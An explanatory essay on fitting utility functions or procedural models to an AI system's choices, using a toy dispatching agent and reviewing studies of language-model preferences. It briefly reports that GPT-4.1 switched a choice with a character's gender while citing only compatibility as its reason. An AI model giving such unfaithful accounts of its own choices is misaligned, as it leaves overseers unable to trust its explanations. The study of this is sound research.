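# Describing an AI system's preferences with a fitted utility function or a procedural model

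## Two ways to describe a system's choices

To learn what an AI system prefers, researchers usually offer it options and record which ones it picks. They can then describe those choices with a utility function or a procedural model. A utility function assigns a number to each option, fitted so that the option with the higher number is the one the system picks, or tends to pick. A procedural model describes choice as a sequence of steps, such as comparing, stopping, eliminating or falling back on a default, and need not weigh everything on one scale. Both approaches come from economics and psychology, where people have argued since the 1950s about which better describes how humans choose.

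The two descriptions can differ widely. In an invented example, a dispatching agent chooses between jobs that differ in how overdue they are and how much they pay.

| Job | Hours overdue | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | €30 |
| B | 2 | €20 |
| C | 4 | €10 |

When two jobs differ in lateness by more than two hours, the agent takes the more overdue one; otherwise it takes the better paid one. A and B differ by exactly two hours, as do B and C, so the agent goes by pay and chooses A over B and B over C. A and C differ by four hours, so it chooses C, the more overdue job, over A, and its three choices form a cycle.

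No utility function reproduces these picks. Picking A over B requires u(A) > u(B), and picking B over C requires u(B) > u(C), so u(A) > u(C). But the agent picks C over A, which requires u(C) > u(A). Still, the agent would make the same picks tomorrow, and a one-sentence rule predicts all of them. Psychologists call this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. It is "lexicographic" because it considers attributes in a fixed order, as a dictionary sorts by first letter and then by second, and a "semiorder" because it treats small differences on the leading attribute as ties.

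### From choices to numbers

A preference relation connects the record of choices to the utility function. For each pair of options, it specifies whether the agent finds one at least as good as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes that many economists take such a comparison to be only a disposition to choose, while most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. When a program's choices are the only evidence, the economists' sense is the natural starting point because it assumes the least about what produces those choices.

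Lecture notes from Columbia University describe two steps for deriving a utility function from an agent's choices. The analyst first looks for a preference relation under which each option the agent chose was at least as good as the available alternatives, and then for numbers that rank the options in the same order. A representation theorem proves that such numbers exist whenever the preferences meet certain conditions.

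With a finite number of options, preferences need to meet only two conditions to have a utility function. They must be complete, so that the agent can compare any two options, and transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Requiring the agent to pick something nearly guarantees completeness. The dispatching agent violates transitivity. The numbers in a utility function represent only the order of the options. If an agent ranks A above B above C, their utilities could be 3, 2, 1 or 100, 2, −7.

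The economist Gérard Debreu extended the result in 1954 to infinite ranges of options, such as every combination of lateness and pay. He needed a further condition, continuity, which rules out sudden reversals of preference between almost identical options. If the builders of the dispatching agent dropped the two-hour threshold, it would always take the more overdue job and use pay only to settle exact ties. These preferences would be complete and transitive, but if lateness and pay could take any value on a continuous scale, no utility function would represent them. Each level of lateness would need its own separate stretch of the number line to leave room for differences in pay, and the line cannot hold that many. The difficulty disappears in practice, for example when lateness is recorded in whole hours and every job pays less than €1,000. The formula 1,000 × hours + pay then gives every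 job a number, and the agent always takes the job with the highest one.

When options involve chance, comparing their average utilities requires numbers whose spacing is meaningful, not just their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one gamble offers an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another an even chance of 0 and 5, so their averages are 3 and 2.5. If the numbers represent only order, an analyst may replace the 5 with a 10, which raises the second gamble's average to 5 and makes it higher than the first's.

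John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to get such numbers from choices between lotteries. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose a different dispatching agent ranks A above B above C, without any cycle, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of A and a 1/4 chance of C. If an analyst sets u(C) = 0 and u(A) = 1, then u(B) must equal the lottery's expected utility, 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. If the analyst instead sets u(C) = 1 and u(A) = 5, then u(B) = 4, which is still three quarters of the way from u(C) to u(A).

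The theorem needs two conditions besides completeness and transitivity. Continuity, in the form that applies to lotteries, requires that if an outcome ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third outcome, at the same probability, leaves their ranking unchanged. An agent whose preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would, and its utility function is unique except for the scale and the zero point. The function therefore allows us to compare differences in utility as well as rank outcomes, so we can say, for example, that the step from C to B is three times the step from B to A. But because the scale and the zero point are arbitrary, we cannot tell from the numbers whether C is terrible or merely dull, or compare one agent's utilities with another's.

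### Is the cycle a mistake?

The money pump is the best-known argument that it is. Suppose the dispatching agent holds job A, and a broker offers to swap it for C and takes €5 out of the pay. The gap in lateness is four hours, so the agent ignores pay and agrees. The broker then offers to swap C for B and takes another €5. The gap is now two hours and B still pays more, so the agent agrees again. For the same reason, it agrees to swap B for A and loses another €5. The agent now holds the job it started with and has lost €15, and the broker can repeat the cycle.

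Vulnerability to money pumps would be a concern if the agent traded with strangers, but it is less clear that it matters elsewhere. In *As-If Behavioral Economics*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) looked for evidence that people who violate the axioms of rational choice end up poorer, less healthy or less happy as a result, and knew of no study that had found any. This lack of evidence concerns humans, who meet few money pumps, and does not show that a deployed program would also avoid harm.

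Some philosophers deny that cyclic preferences need correcting. Larry Temkin has argued that what matters in a comparison can depend on which options are compared. Speed might decide between two cars and safety between another two, so the choices need not form a consistent ranking. The dispatching agent fits this description well. John Broome replies that if the alternative makes a difference, it belongs in the description of the option, so "C when A is the alternative" and "C when B is the alternative" are different options. Described this way, the agent's picks no longer form a cycle, and a utility function can fit them again. However, the number assigned to C against A implies nothing about C against any other job, so the function no longer predicts choices from pairs that the analyst has not already observed.

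### As-if and process readings

None of these theorems implies that the agent calculates utilities. For example, the choices of the agent without a threshold match the formula 1,000 × hours + pay exactly, but its program only compares lateness and, if there is a tie, compares pay. The program doesn't contain the number 1,000 or do any multiplication or addition.

Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage relied on this gap when they defended expected utility theory in 1948. They claimed only that people choose as if they calculated and compared expected utilities, and they did not think that failing to find the calculation counted against the theory. In 1953, Friedman extended this view to economics in general. On the as-if reading, a model is a claim about which choices will occur, and the analyst can be agnostic about what produces them or even believe that the mechanism in the model is a fiction.

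In 1955, Herbert Simon argued instead that real choosers have too little information and computing power to maximise over all their options. He proposed models in which they search through options and stop when they find one that is good enough. A model of this kind suggests a process reading, the claim that the chooser really goes through the steps, or holds the quantities, that the model names.

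Claiming that a model describes how a system chooses, and not only what it chooses, is riskier because evidence other than the choices can refute it. Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013) tested two such claims about how people choose between gambles in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*. If people weigh and add, they should examine each gamble as a whole, combining its payoffs with its probabilities. The priority heuristic instead compares the gambles' smallest gains, then the probabilities of those gains, then the largest gains, and stops as soon as a difference is big enough. People who use it should look back and forth between gambles. The researchers hid the payoffs and probabilities behind boxes on a screen and recorded which ones people opened. In the first experiment, the direction of search fitted the heuristic better, but how often people opened each box fitted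 neither account. In the second, people seemed to use the heuristic in difficult problems and to make more trade-offs in easy ones.

The steps in a procedural model are not necessarily the steps a system follows. The priority heuristic requires people to work out whether two gains differ by a tenth of the largest one. Whether they do that is an empirical question, as is whether they multiply utilities by probabilities. The dispatching agent is an easy case only because its builder can open the program and read the rule.

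Berg and Gigerenzer object to models that sit awkwardly between the two readings. Behavioural economists had promised more realistic psychology, but in their view the field mostly kept the utility function and added parameters with psychological names. Prospect theory, the field's most famous product, has a person distort every probability, transform every payoff, multiply, add, repeat this for each gamble and choose the one with the largest total. This requires more arithmetic than expected utility theory and is hardly a more believable account of how someone decides. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of fairness adds weights for being ahead of others and for falling behind them. When players of a bargaining game share equally, the fitted weights differ from zero, and the model then attributes the sharing to the preferences that the weights represent. Berg and Gigerenzer consider this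 little more than circular reasoning. Gigerenzer (2018) repeated the criticism and held that behavioural economics would have gone in an entirely different direction had it followed Simon.

A utility function can be fitted to the dispatching agent's choices just as easily. An analyst could score each job by its pay, plus a bonus of €100 if it is more than two hours later than its rival. A then beats B 30 to 20, B beats C 20 to 10, and C beats A 110 to 30. These scores reproduce the cycle, and the analyst could name the bonus "urgency aversion" and publish its size. But any bonus above €20 reproduces the same three picks, and the agent doesn't add a bonus when it chooses. The good fit is evidence of what the agent will pick, but it is not evidence that the agent has an aversion to urgency worth €100.

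The complaint has limits. A forecaster who only wants to predict which job the agent will take next doesn't need to know whether the bonus is real. Berg and Gigerenzer themselves grant that adding parameters to a standard model allows clean statistical tests, since the old model is the special case in which the new parameters have no effect. But the complaint does rule out concluding, from a better fit alone, that a parameter corresponds to something in the chooser.

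People often make that move with AI systems, because they now infer a system's values, its attitude to risk and sometimes its welfare from utilities fitted to its choices. In *Sparks of Rationality*, for instance, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) estimated utility curves and loss aversion from a language model's answers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers typically describe a misaligned system as one whose learned utility function differs from the one humans intended, which assumes that there is a utility function to compare. An auditor who fitted a weighted sum of pay and lateness to the dispatching agent's choices would obtain an exchange rate in euros per hour of delay, and would conclude that the agent would leave any job waiting for enough money. In fact, the agent will not pass over a job that is three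 hours later than the alternative for any sum, but it will pass over one that is up to two hours later for one extra euro.

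## Setting the options and collecting the choices

Before collecting data on the dispatching agent, an analyst has to decide what options the agent is choosing between and how to ask it to choose. Either decision can favour the utility function or the procedural model in advance. For example, the agent's choices among jobs A, B and C form a cycle only if the analyst defines an option as a job with a certain lateness and pay. If the analyst defines the options in more detail, the cycle disappears, and with enough detail a utility function can fit any set of choices.

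### A utility function for any behaviour

The analyst could instead treat whole working days, rather than jobs, as the options. A day is the full list, in order, of the pairs of jobs the agent saw and the picks it made. The analyst assigns 1 to every day on which all the picks follow the two-hour rule, and 0 to every other day. The agent always produces a day with the highest value, 1, so it maximises this function. The cycle doesn't prevent this, because the function assigns values to whole days and not to individual jobs such as A and B.

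The scoring has to be all or nothing. If the function gave one point for each pick that matched the rule, an agent could sometimes score higher by breaking the rule once, for instance if that let it run longer and collect more points. The dispatching agent never breaks its rule, so it would not be maximising that function.

The same recipe fits a dispatcher that takes whichever job comes first on the list, and even one that flips a coin, since the analyst can give every day a 1. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this observation to argue that theorems about consistent preferences do not by themselves show that an AI system has goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* disputes his conclusion but grants that even if a creature merely twitches, some utility function makes twitching the best thing it could do.

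A utility function over jobs is useful because it is shorter than the data. Twenty jobs make 190 pairs, and if the picks are consistent, twenty numbers predict the pick in every pair. The function over days doesn't shorten the description, because the analyst needs the two-hour rule both to decide which days get a 1 and to predict the next pick. It only restates the procedural model in the notation of utility theory.

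We therefore learn little from the claim that a system maximises utility until we restrict what utility may depend on. The post *a simple toy coherence theorem* begins by letting utility depend only on the system's state at a fixed final time. At each step, the current state and the system's action together determine the next state.

Under this restriction, the broker's trades from the money pump can conflict with utility maximisation. Suppose the final state consists of the agent's job and money. The three swaps leave the agent with the same job and €15 less, so if more money is better, no utility function over final states makes them the best choice. But the analyst had to assume that final states matter and that money is good. If all final states had the same value, any behaviour would be optimal again. The analyst could justify the assumption if, for example, the builder had trained the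 agent by scoring its takings at the end of the day, because trading in circles would then have lowered its score. The analyst would have to check that this particular system was trained that way.

### Redescribing the outcomes

John Broome's redescription, which let a utility function fit the agent's cycle, works like the function over days, but on a smaller scale. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) shows that splitting one option in two is enough to remove any cycle of three. For the dispatching agent, "A when B is the alternative" can be assigned a 4, B a 3, C a 2 and "A when C is the alternative" a 1. The agent then picks the option with the higher number in all three choices.

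Broome saw this as a danger for anyone who relies on consistency alone. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he argued against the view that no single preference is irrational, although some combinations are. If people may split one option into several whenever they like, no combination is irrational either. The analyst of a program is in much the same position as Broome's opponent, because the analyst has no view about what the program ought to prefer and can test only whether its preferences are consistent.

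Splitting one option into two, depending on the alternative, sometimes seems fair. Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. "Home, and a coward" is plausibly a different outcome from "home". Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor who wants only high returns, yet prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Splitting "Fiat" by its alternative would remove this cycle too, even though the return on a Fiat share, which is all Herb cares about, is the same whatever else is on offer.

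Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if the difference "makes it rational to have a preference between them". Filipović objects that this is hard to apply. Suppose Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly for having turned down a trip to the mountains. We can't decide whether feeling silly makes staying home a different outcome until we know whether it is a good reason for a preference, which is what the principle was supposed to settle.

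James Dreier proposed asking the chooser instead. The split is legitimate if Maurice cares about what he turned down, but not if he hadn't noticed the cycle. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies with the example of Mauricette, whose choices form the same cycle, but because she feels homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. Asking her about home and mountaineering wouldn't reveal this, so the analyst would have to ask about every pairing. Mamou thinks decision theory assumes a description that contains everything relevant to the chooser, and can't be used to judge whether that description is right.

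An analyst who wants to predict a program's choices can use a less demanding standard than rationality. A difference between options may count if the analyst can name it in advance and recognise it in pairs they have not yet seen. "Leaves a job waiting that is more than two hours later" meets this standard, but "A when C is the alternative" does not. If the analyst adds the first as an attribute, the €100 urgency bonus from the earlier example can become a €100 penalty for leaving such a job waiting. The scores then also predict new pairs, as long as no two jobs differ in pay by €100 or more.

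| What the description of an option includes | Can a utility function fit the cycle? | Does it predict new pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Hours overdue and pay | No | – |
| Also whether a job more than two hours later is left waiting | Yes | Yes |
| The job and the name of its rival | Yes, like any other picks | No |
| The whole day's history | Yes, like any other behaviour | Only by consulting the rule |

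The second row is the contentious one because its utility function includes the two-hour threshold taken from the procedure. Whether that counts as a success for the utility approach depends on when the analyst added the threshold as an attribute. If they listed it before seeing any choices, the function's predictions could have failed. If they added it because the first function failed, the new function is a hypothesis that only new choices can test.

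### Forced choices and neutral answers

Once the options are fixed, researchers often show a language model two of them and require it to choose one, as the *Utility Engineering* study did in 2025. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) showed eight models pairs of films from a list of 200, asked which film they preferred, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They collected 20,000 comparisons per model. They forced the choice because developers train models to hedge when asked for an opinion, and a binary question gets around the hedging.

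A forced choice leaves the system no way to report a tie, which guarantees completeness but not transitivity. Three options make three pairs and eight possible patterns of picks, two of which are cycles, so a system that chose by coin flip would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. In Jee and Shaw's data, 3.8% to 12.7% of triples formed cycles, depending on the model, so the format alone does not explain the low rate of cycles.

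Forcing an answer can still hide the evidence that distinguishes the two descriptions. Suppose the dispatching agent has three jobs that all pay €20 and are 0, 2 and 4 hours overdue. Its rule doesn't rank the first job against the second, or the second against the third, because the pay is the same and a two-hour gap in lateness is too small to count. Suppose also that its builder has it take whichever job is listed first in such cases.

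| Pair | Most overdue job listed first | Least overdue job listed first | "Equal" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 hours | 2 hours | 0 hours | Equal |
| 2 and 4 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours | Equal |
| 0 and 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |

If the list always puts the most overdue job first, the agent appears to rank jobs by lateness, and a utility function equal to the hours overdue fits its choices perfectly. If the list runs the other way, the same agent's choices form a cycle, which no utility function can fit. If the agent may answer "equal", its answers also rule out a utility function, because two ties would give all three jobs the same number, yet the agent takes the third over the first. These answers also show the reason, which is that the agent ignores each small difference in lateness but gives a lot of weight to the two combined.

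*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when language models may decline to choose. It compared the stated preferences of 24 models (their answers to general questions about priorities) with their revealed preferences (their choices in described situations). The stated part covered 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The researchers used five question templates to ask which of two values should take priority, and presented each pair in both orders, for 1,200 questions per model. The revealed part used 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must take one of two actions. Each choice counted as a win for the values that supported the chosen action and a loss for those that supported the other, and the researchers ranked the values from these wins and losses.

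In the forced version, the models had to choose one of two values. In the expanded version, they could also answer that the two were equal or that it depended. When the stated-preference questions allowed these neutral answers, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. The forced version would have recorded a priority in each of these cases.

Mahajan and colleagues then compared each model's two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They left neutral answers out of the rankings.

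| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for LLaMA-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher across models; about 0.7 for LLaMA-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The first row alone suggests that this LLaMA model did not act on its stated values, while the second alone suggests that it largely did. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the difference to neutral answers removing weak comparisons from the stated ranking and leaving the firm ones. The fall in the third row is harder to interpret because many models answered most dilemmas neutrally. That left few decisive choices to build a ranking from, so a correlation near zero could reflect the shortage of data as easily as a conflict between stated values and choices. Mahajan and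 colleagues call the correlation an unreliable summary in this case.

Discarding the neutral answers also discards the distinction between "equal" and "depends". A utility function can represent "equal" by giving two options the same number, but "depends" is harder to represent because it may mean that the question left out something that matters. For the dispatching agent, whether lateness or pay takes priority depends on whether the gap in lateness exceeds two hours, so a builder forced to name one would misdescribe the agent.

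The researchers also tried to make the models act on their stated rankings. They put each model's ranking into its instructions and told it to follow a lexicographic procedure: find the highest-ranked value behind each action, then choose the action whose value ranked higher. The instructions rarely brought the stated ranking closer to the one inferred from the model's choices, and often moved the two further apart. This is evidence against assuming that a model handles dilemmas by applying its stated ranking strictly from the top, although a model may also fail to follow a long instruction.

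### Order, repetition and wording

The lists of jobs showed how a fixed order can make a default look like a preference. The usual remedy is to vary the order, and Jee and Shaw randomised it on every query. In the two tied pairs, the dispatching agent always takes the job listed first, and the analyst can see this only by recording the order along with each pick. If the analyst randomises the order but keeps only the totals, each pair splits about evenly, and the agent seems to choose at random between jobs it values about equally.

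Repeating a question doesn't reveal a positional default either, because a model that always picks the first option gives perfectly stable answers. A language model's temperature setting controls how much chance enters into its choice of words; at zero, it gives its most probable answer. Jee and Shaw put the same comparison to each model ten times at temperature zero, and on average between 95.9% and 100% of the answers matched the majority answer for the pair. The exceptions were mostly pairs of films that the model ranked close together. Mahajan and colleagues, who also used temperature zero, take the stability of their rankings to show that the rankings reflect real propensities of the models. That stability rules out chance in the sampling, but not a positional default. At higher temperatures, repetition gives the share of the time that a system picks each option, which models of noisy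 choice require.

Rewording a question tests whether a model's answer depends on the options or on the phrasing. Jee and Shaw asked four of their models which film they preferred, which they liked more, and which was closer to their taste. Within each model, the resulting rankings had an average correlation between 0.843 and 0.884. A fourth wording asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, and its ranking correlated with the others at only about 0.26 to 0.31. The researchers had expected this because the fourth wording asks about the audience. They had also set their pass marks before the analysis, so they could not decide afterwards which disagreements to excuse. The low correlation still matters for predicting how a deployed system will choose, since users may ask for recommendations more often than they ask about the model's taste.

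### Changing the context

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, varied the situation as well as the wording. They wrote 23 general questions about moral choices, risk, fairness, reciprocity and a few other subjects, with ten paraphrases of each. They measured a model's stated preference for a principle, such as paying people by contribution, as the share of a question's 11 versions in which the model favoured it. They then wrote 124 concrete scenarios in which the same principles conflicted, changing one factor at a time, such as the number of people at risk, the gender of the person deciding, or what other people had chosen.

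They measured the gap between answers to the general versions and answers to the scenarios in two ways. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far two probability distributions differ. Absolute deviation measures the change in the share of answers that favour a principle. If a principle wins 9 of the 11 general versions and 5 of 10 scenarios, its share falls from 0.818 to 0.5, a deviation of 0.318. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models differed more on Kullback–Leibler divergence, at 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. They also differed in which subjects produced large deviations. GPT-4.1 deviated most on reciprocity (0.617), where Gemini deviated by only 0.288.

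These averages are rough because each general question had only five or six scenarios, and a single changed answer can move the deviation by almost 0.2. The general questions also don't always match what the scenarios test. One is whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when choosing partners, which is about human behaviour. A model could answer yes and then choose differently for the character it plays without contradicting itself.

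In one scenario, "Peter" chooses between an attractive partner and one who earns more, and GPT-4.1 picked the attractive one. When "Kate" faced the same choice, with the same attributes in the same order, it picked the higher earner. Neither the order nor the partners' attributes can explain the switch. When the researchers asked for a reason, GPT-4.1 cited compatibility and did not mention gender, so its explanation would have been a poor basis for a procedural model of its choices. A utility function over the partners' looks and income can't fit both choices either, unless the analyst includes the chooser's gender in the description of the option.

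In another comparison, GPT-4.1 said it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It chose to swerve an autonomous car away from five pedestrians and into one other person, but not into two. Gu and colleagues interpret this as a switch from a utilitarian principle to one that forbids causing harm. A single utility function gives the same answers if it weighs each person hit by swerving between 2.5 and 5 times as heavily as each person hit by driving on. With a weight of 3, hitting one person counts as 3, which is less than the 5 for driving on, and hitting two counts as 6. To distinguish a change of principle from a fixed weight, the researchers would have needed to vary both numbers more widely, for example by asking about two people against fifty.

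Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but excluded it from the comparison. It made choices in the concrete scenarios, but across most subjects it gave neutral answers to an average of 84% of the general questions, even though the prompts required a choice. Forced-choice prompts therefore produce choices only when the model complies. Mahajan and colleagues likewise dropped models from their correlations if more than 99% of their answers were neutral. Both exclusions are reasonable because there was almost nothing to correlate, but the remaining models are unusually likely to state a ranking.

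All these questions are hypothetical, so nothing happens to the model or anyone else after it answers. An analyst can instead have the system carry out its choice, as researchers have done by having models perform the tasks they picked. The dispatching agent, for example, would send a driver to the job.

### A checklist for collecting choices

1. List the attributes of an option before collecting any choices. If the analyst may later add the rival option or the history, a utility function will always fit. If the list omits an attribute that the system responds to, the picks may form cycles that wrongly favour a procedural model.
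2. Offer "equal" and "depends" as separate answers, and keep both in the data. Forced choice manufactures a complete ranking, which favours a utility function. Dropping the neutral answers favours it too, because only the decisive comparisons remain.
3. Show every pair in both orders and record the order. A fixed order lets a positional default pass for a preference, and where the order follows an attribute such as lateness, a utility function gets the credit. If the order varies and nobody records it, the default looks like noise, which a utility function with an allowance for error can absorb.
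4. Repeat questions at the temperature the system will run at in use. Stable answers at temperature zero favour neither description, since a fixed rule and a fixed ranking are equally repeatable.
5. Reword each question, and report the wordings separately. Pooling them produces an average ranking that suits a utility function, even if no single wording would have produced it.
6. Change one feature of the situation at a time, and in several steps. With only two steps, a threshold and a weight can fit equally well, and the analyst will tend to see whichever they expected.
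7. Have the system carry out at least some of its choices. Hypothetical questions favour a utility function by omission, because they can't show the system giving up halfway or falling back on a default, and those are steps that a procedural model can describe.

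## Fitting a utility function

A system often chooses differently when it faces the same choice again. A language model at temperature 1 might pick option x over option y eight times in ten. An ordinary utility function cannot represent this, because it implies that the system always picks the option with the higher utility. Analysts therefore usually fit a random utility model, which turns the difference between two options' utilities into the probability of picking one over the other.

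### From utilities to probabilities

A random utility model gives each option a fixed utility and adds a new random error to it each time the system makes a choice. Of two options, the system picks the one with the higher total. If one option has a much higher utility, the system picks it almost every time, because the errors are rarely large enough to reverse the order. If the utilities are equal, the system picks each option half the time.

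The exact probability depends on the distribution of the errors. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses a logistic function of the difference in utility:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))))

A lead of 0 gives x a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 5 gives 99%. The formula follows from random utility if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which large positive errors are more common than large negative ones.

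The Thurstonian model goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927. Its errors follow the normal distribution, the familiar symmetrical bell curve, and some options can be noisier than others. Each option x has a mean utility μx and a variance σx², and

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Here, z is x's lead over y divided by the typical size of the noise in the comparison. If x leads by 1 and σ is 0.5 for both options, x wins with probability Φ(1.41), or 92%. If σ is 2 for both, the same lead gives a probability of only Φ(0.35), or 64%.

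### Estimating the numbers

The analyst estimates the utilities, and in the Thurstonian model also the variances, by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose a system picks x over y in nine trials out of ten. If its probability of picking x is p, the likelihood of that record is p⁹(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.9, where it equals 0.039, compared with 0.001 at p = 0.5 and 0.009 at p = 0.99. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 0.9 when the utility of x exceeds that of y by 2.2, so 2.2 is the estimated difference.

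With more options, the analyst multiplies the likelihoods of all the pairs, and a computer adjusts all the utilities together until no change raises the product. Each utility now affects the predictions for several pairs, so the best fit may not match every pair exactly. If the system also picks y over z nine times in ten, the utility of x should exceed that of z by 4.4, and the model predicts that the system will pick x over z in 98.8% of trials. But if the system picks x over z only nine times in ten as well, no set of utilities matches all three rates. The best fit then predicts 84% for x over y, 84% for y over z and 96% for x over z.

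As with utilities derived from lotteries, the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every utility, or multiplying every μ and every σ in the Thurstonian formula by ten, leaves the probabilities the same, so the analyst has to choose both. The analyst can fix the zero point by setting the average utility to zero, for example. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes the unit by giving the errors a standard size, so it measures utility in units of noise. A system that answers more consistently will therefore have more widely spread utilities than a less consistent one, even if both rank the options in the same order.

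### A perfect fit to the dispatching agent

Suppose an analyst shows the dispatching agent only jobs that are either equally overdue or at least three hours apart, and that pay between €10 and €30. The agent takes the better paid of two equally overdue jobs, and otherwise takes the more overdue one. No pair differs by one or two hours, so the cycle from the original example never appears. The analyst fits a simple formula:

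utility = pay + w × hours overdue

Here w is an exchange rate in euros per hour of delay. When two jobs are equally overdue, the formula favours the better paid one whatever w is. Otherwise, it must favour the more overdue job even in the hardest case, where that job is only three hours more overdue and pays €20 less. This requires 3w > 20, so w must be above about 6.67. Every such w fits all the choices, so the analyst could report that the agent values an hour of delay at €7 or at €1,000.

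A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't solve this problem, and it adds another. The analyst now needs a logit scale, k, which controls how sharply the choice responds to a difference in utility. The probability of a pick is the logistic function of k times that difference. Take three jobs from the menu, with w set to 10:

| Job | Hours overdue | Pay | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | €30 | 30 |
| E | 3 | €10 | 40 |
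| F | 3 | €20 | 50 |

The agent picks E over D, F over D and F over E, as the utilities predict. The likelihood of these three picks depends on k:

| k | E over D | F over D | F over E | Likelihood of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 98% | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.99 |
| 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.9999 |

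Because the agent never makes an error, a larger k always makes its record more probable. The likelihood approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no value of k is best. A computer searching for the best value would keep raising k until it ran out of time or precision.

Analysts usually prevent this with a regulariser, a penalty on large parameters that they subtract from the log-likelihood. Suppose the penalty is λk², where the analyst chooses λ, and w stays at 10. The best k is then 0.34 if λ is 1, 0.72 if λ is 0.01, and 1.14 if λ is 0.0001. The agent behaves the same in all three cases, so the reported k depends on the analyst's penalty and doesn't measure anything about the agent.

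The regulariser also selects a value for w. If the analyst puts a very weak penalty on the squared weights on pay and lateness, the fit makes the closest choices on the menu as clear as possible. Among equally overdue jobs, the closest choice is between two whose pay differs by the smallest available step. Among the other pairs, it is the hardest case above, in which the more overdue job leads by 3w − 20. The fit settles where these two leads are equal. That happens at w = 10 if pay comes in steps of €10 and at w = 7 if it comes in steps of €1, so the agent's apparent price for an hour of delay falls by €3 because the analyst listed more jobs.

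Occasional errors would keep k finite even without a penalty, because a very large k would make those errors almost impossible. If the errors were more common in some pairs than in others, they would also narrow the range of w.

### Five hundred outcomes

The best-known application to language models is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), and later studies have copied much of its method. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then asked models which of two states they would prefer and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The main text lists 18 open-weight and five proprietary models, and an appendix lists ten more open-weight ones. For most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times at temperature 1. They showed each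 pair in both orders, pooled the answers and fitted a Thurstonian model with a mean and a variance for each state.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would be expensive. The researchers started with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted initial utilities. They then added pairs whose fitted utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, refitted the model, and repeated these steps. Close pairs are more informative because the answer to a one-sided pair is nearly certain in advance. In a logistic model, the information in one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first outcome. This is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.01 for a pair that goes one way 99% of the time. For the same number of questions, this method gave more accurate utilities than random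 sampling.

In an optional last step, the analyst adds the fitted model's confident predictions for pairs the language model wasn't asked about, then fits the utilities again. These predictions aren't evidence about the language model, so any score that included them would overstate how well the utility function fits.

When models had no firm preference between two outcomes, some picked the same letter regardless of the order of the outcomes. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie. Pooling the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split. Across a wide range of models, pooling made the utilities considerably better at predicting choices left out of the fitting.

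That is good evidence that choosing the same letter in both orders often goes with near-indifference. But pooling the orders can also hide a rule. In the earlier example, three equally paid jobs are 0, 2 and 4 hours overdue. When two jobs are two hours apart, the dispatching agent defaults to a position, so pooling both orders gives a 50–50 split. When they are four hours apart, it always picks the more overdue job. The best Bradley–Terry fit predicts that the agent picks the more overdue job 68% of the time when the gap is two hours and 82% of the time when it is four. The analyst would conclude that the agent has a mild, noisy preference for overdue jobs, although it never chooses at random.

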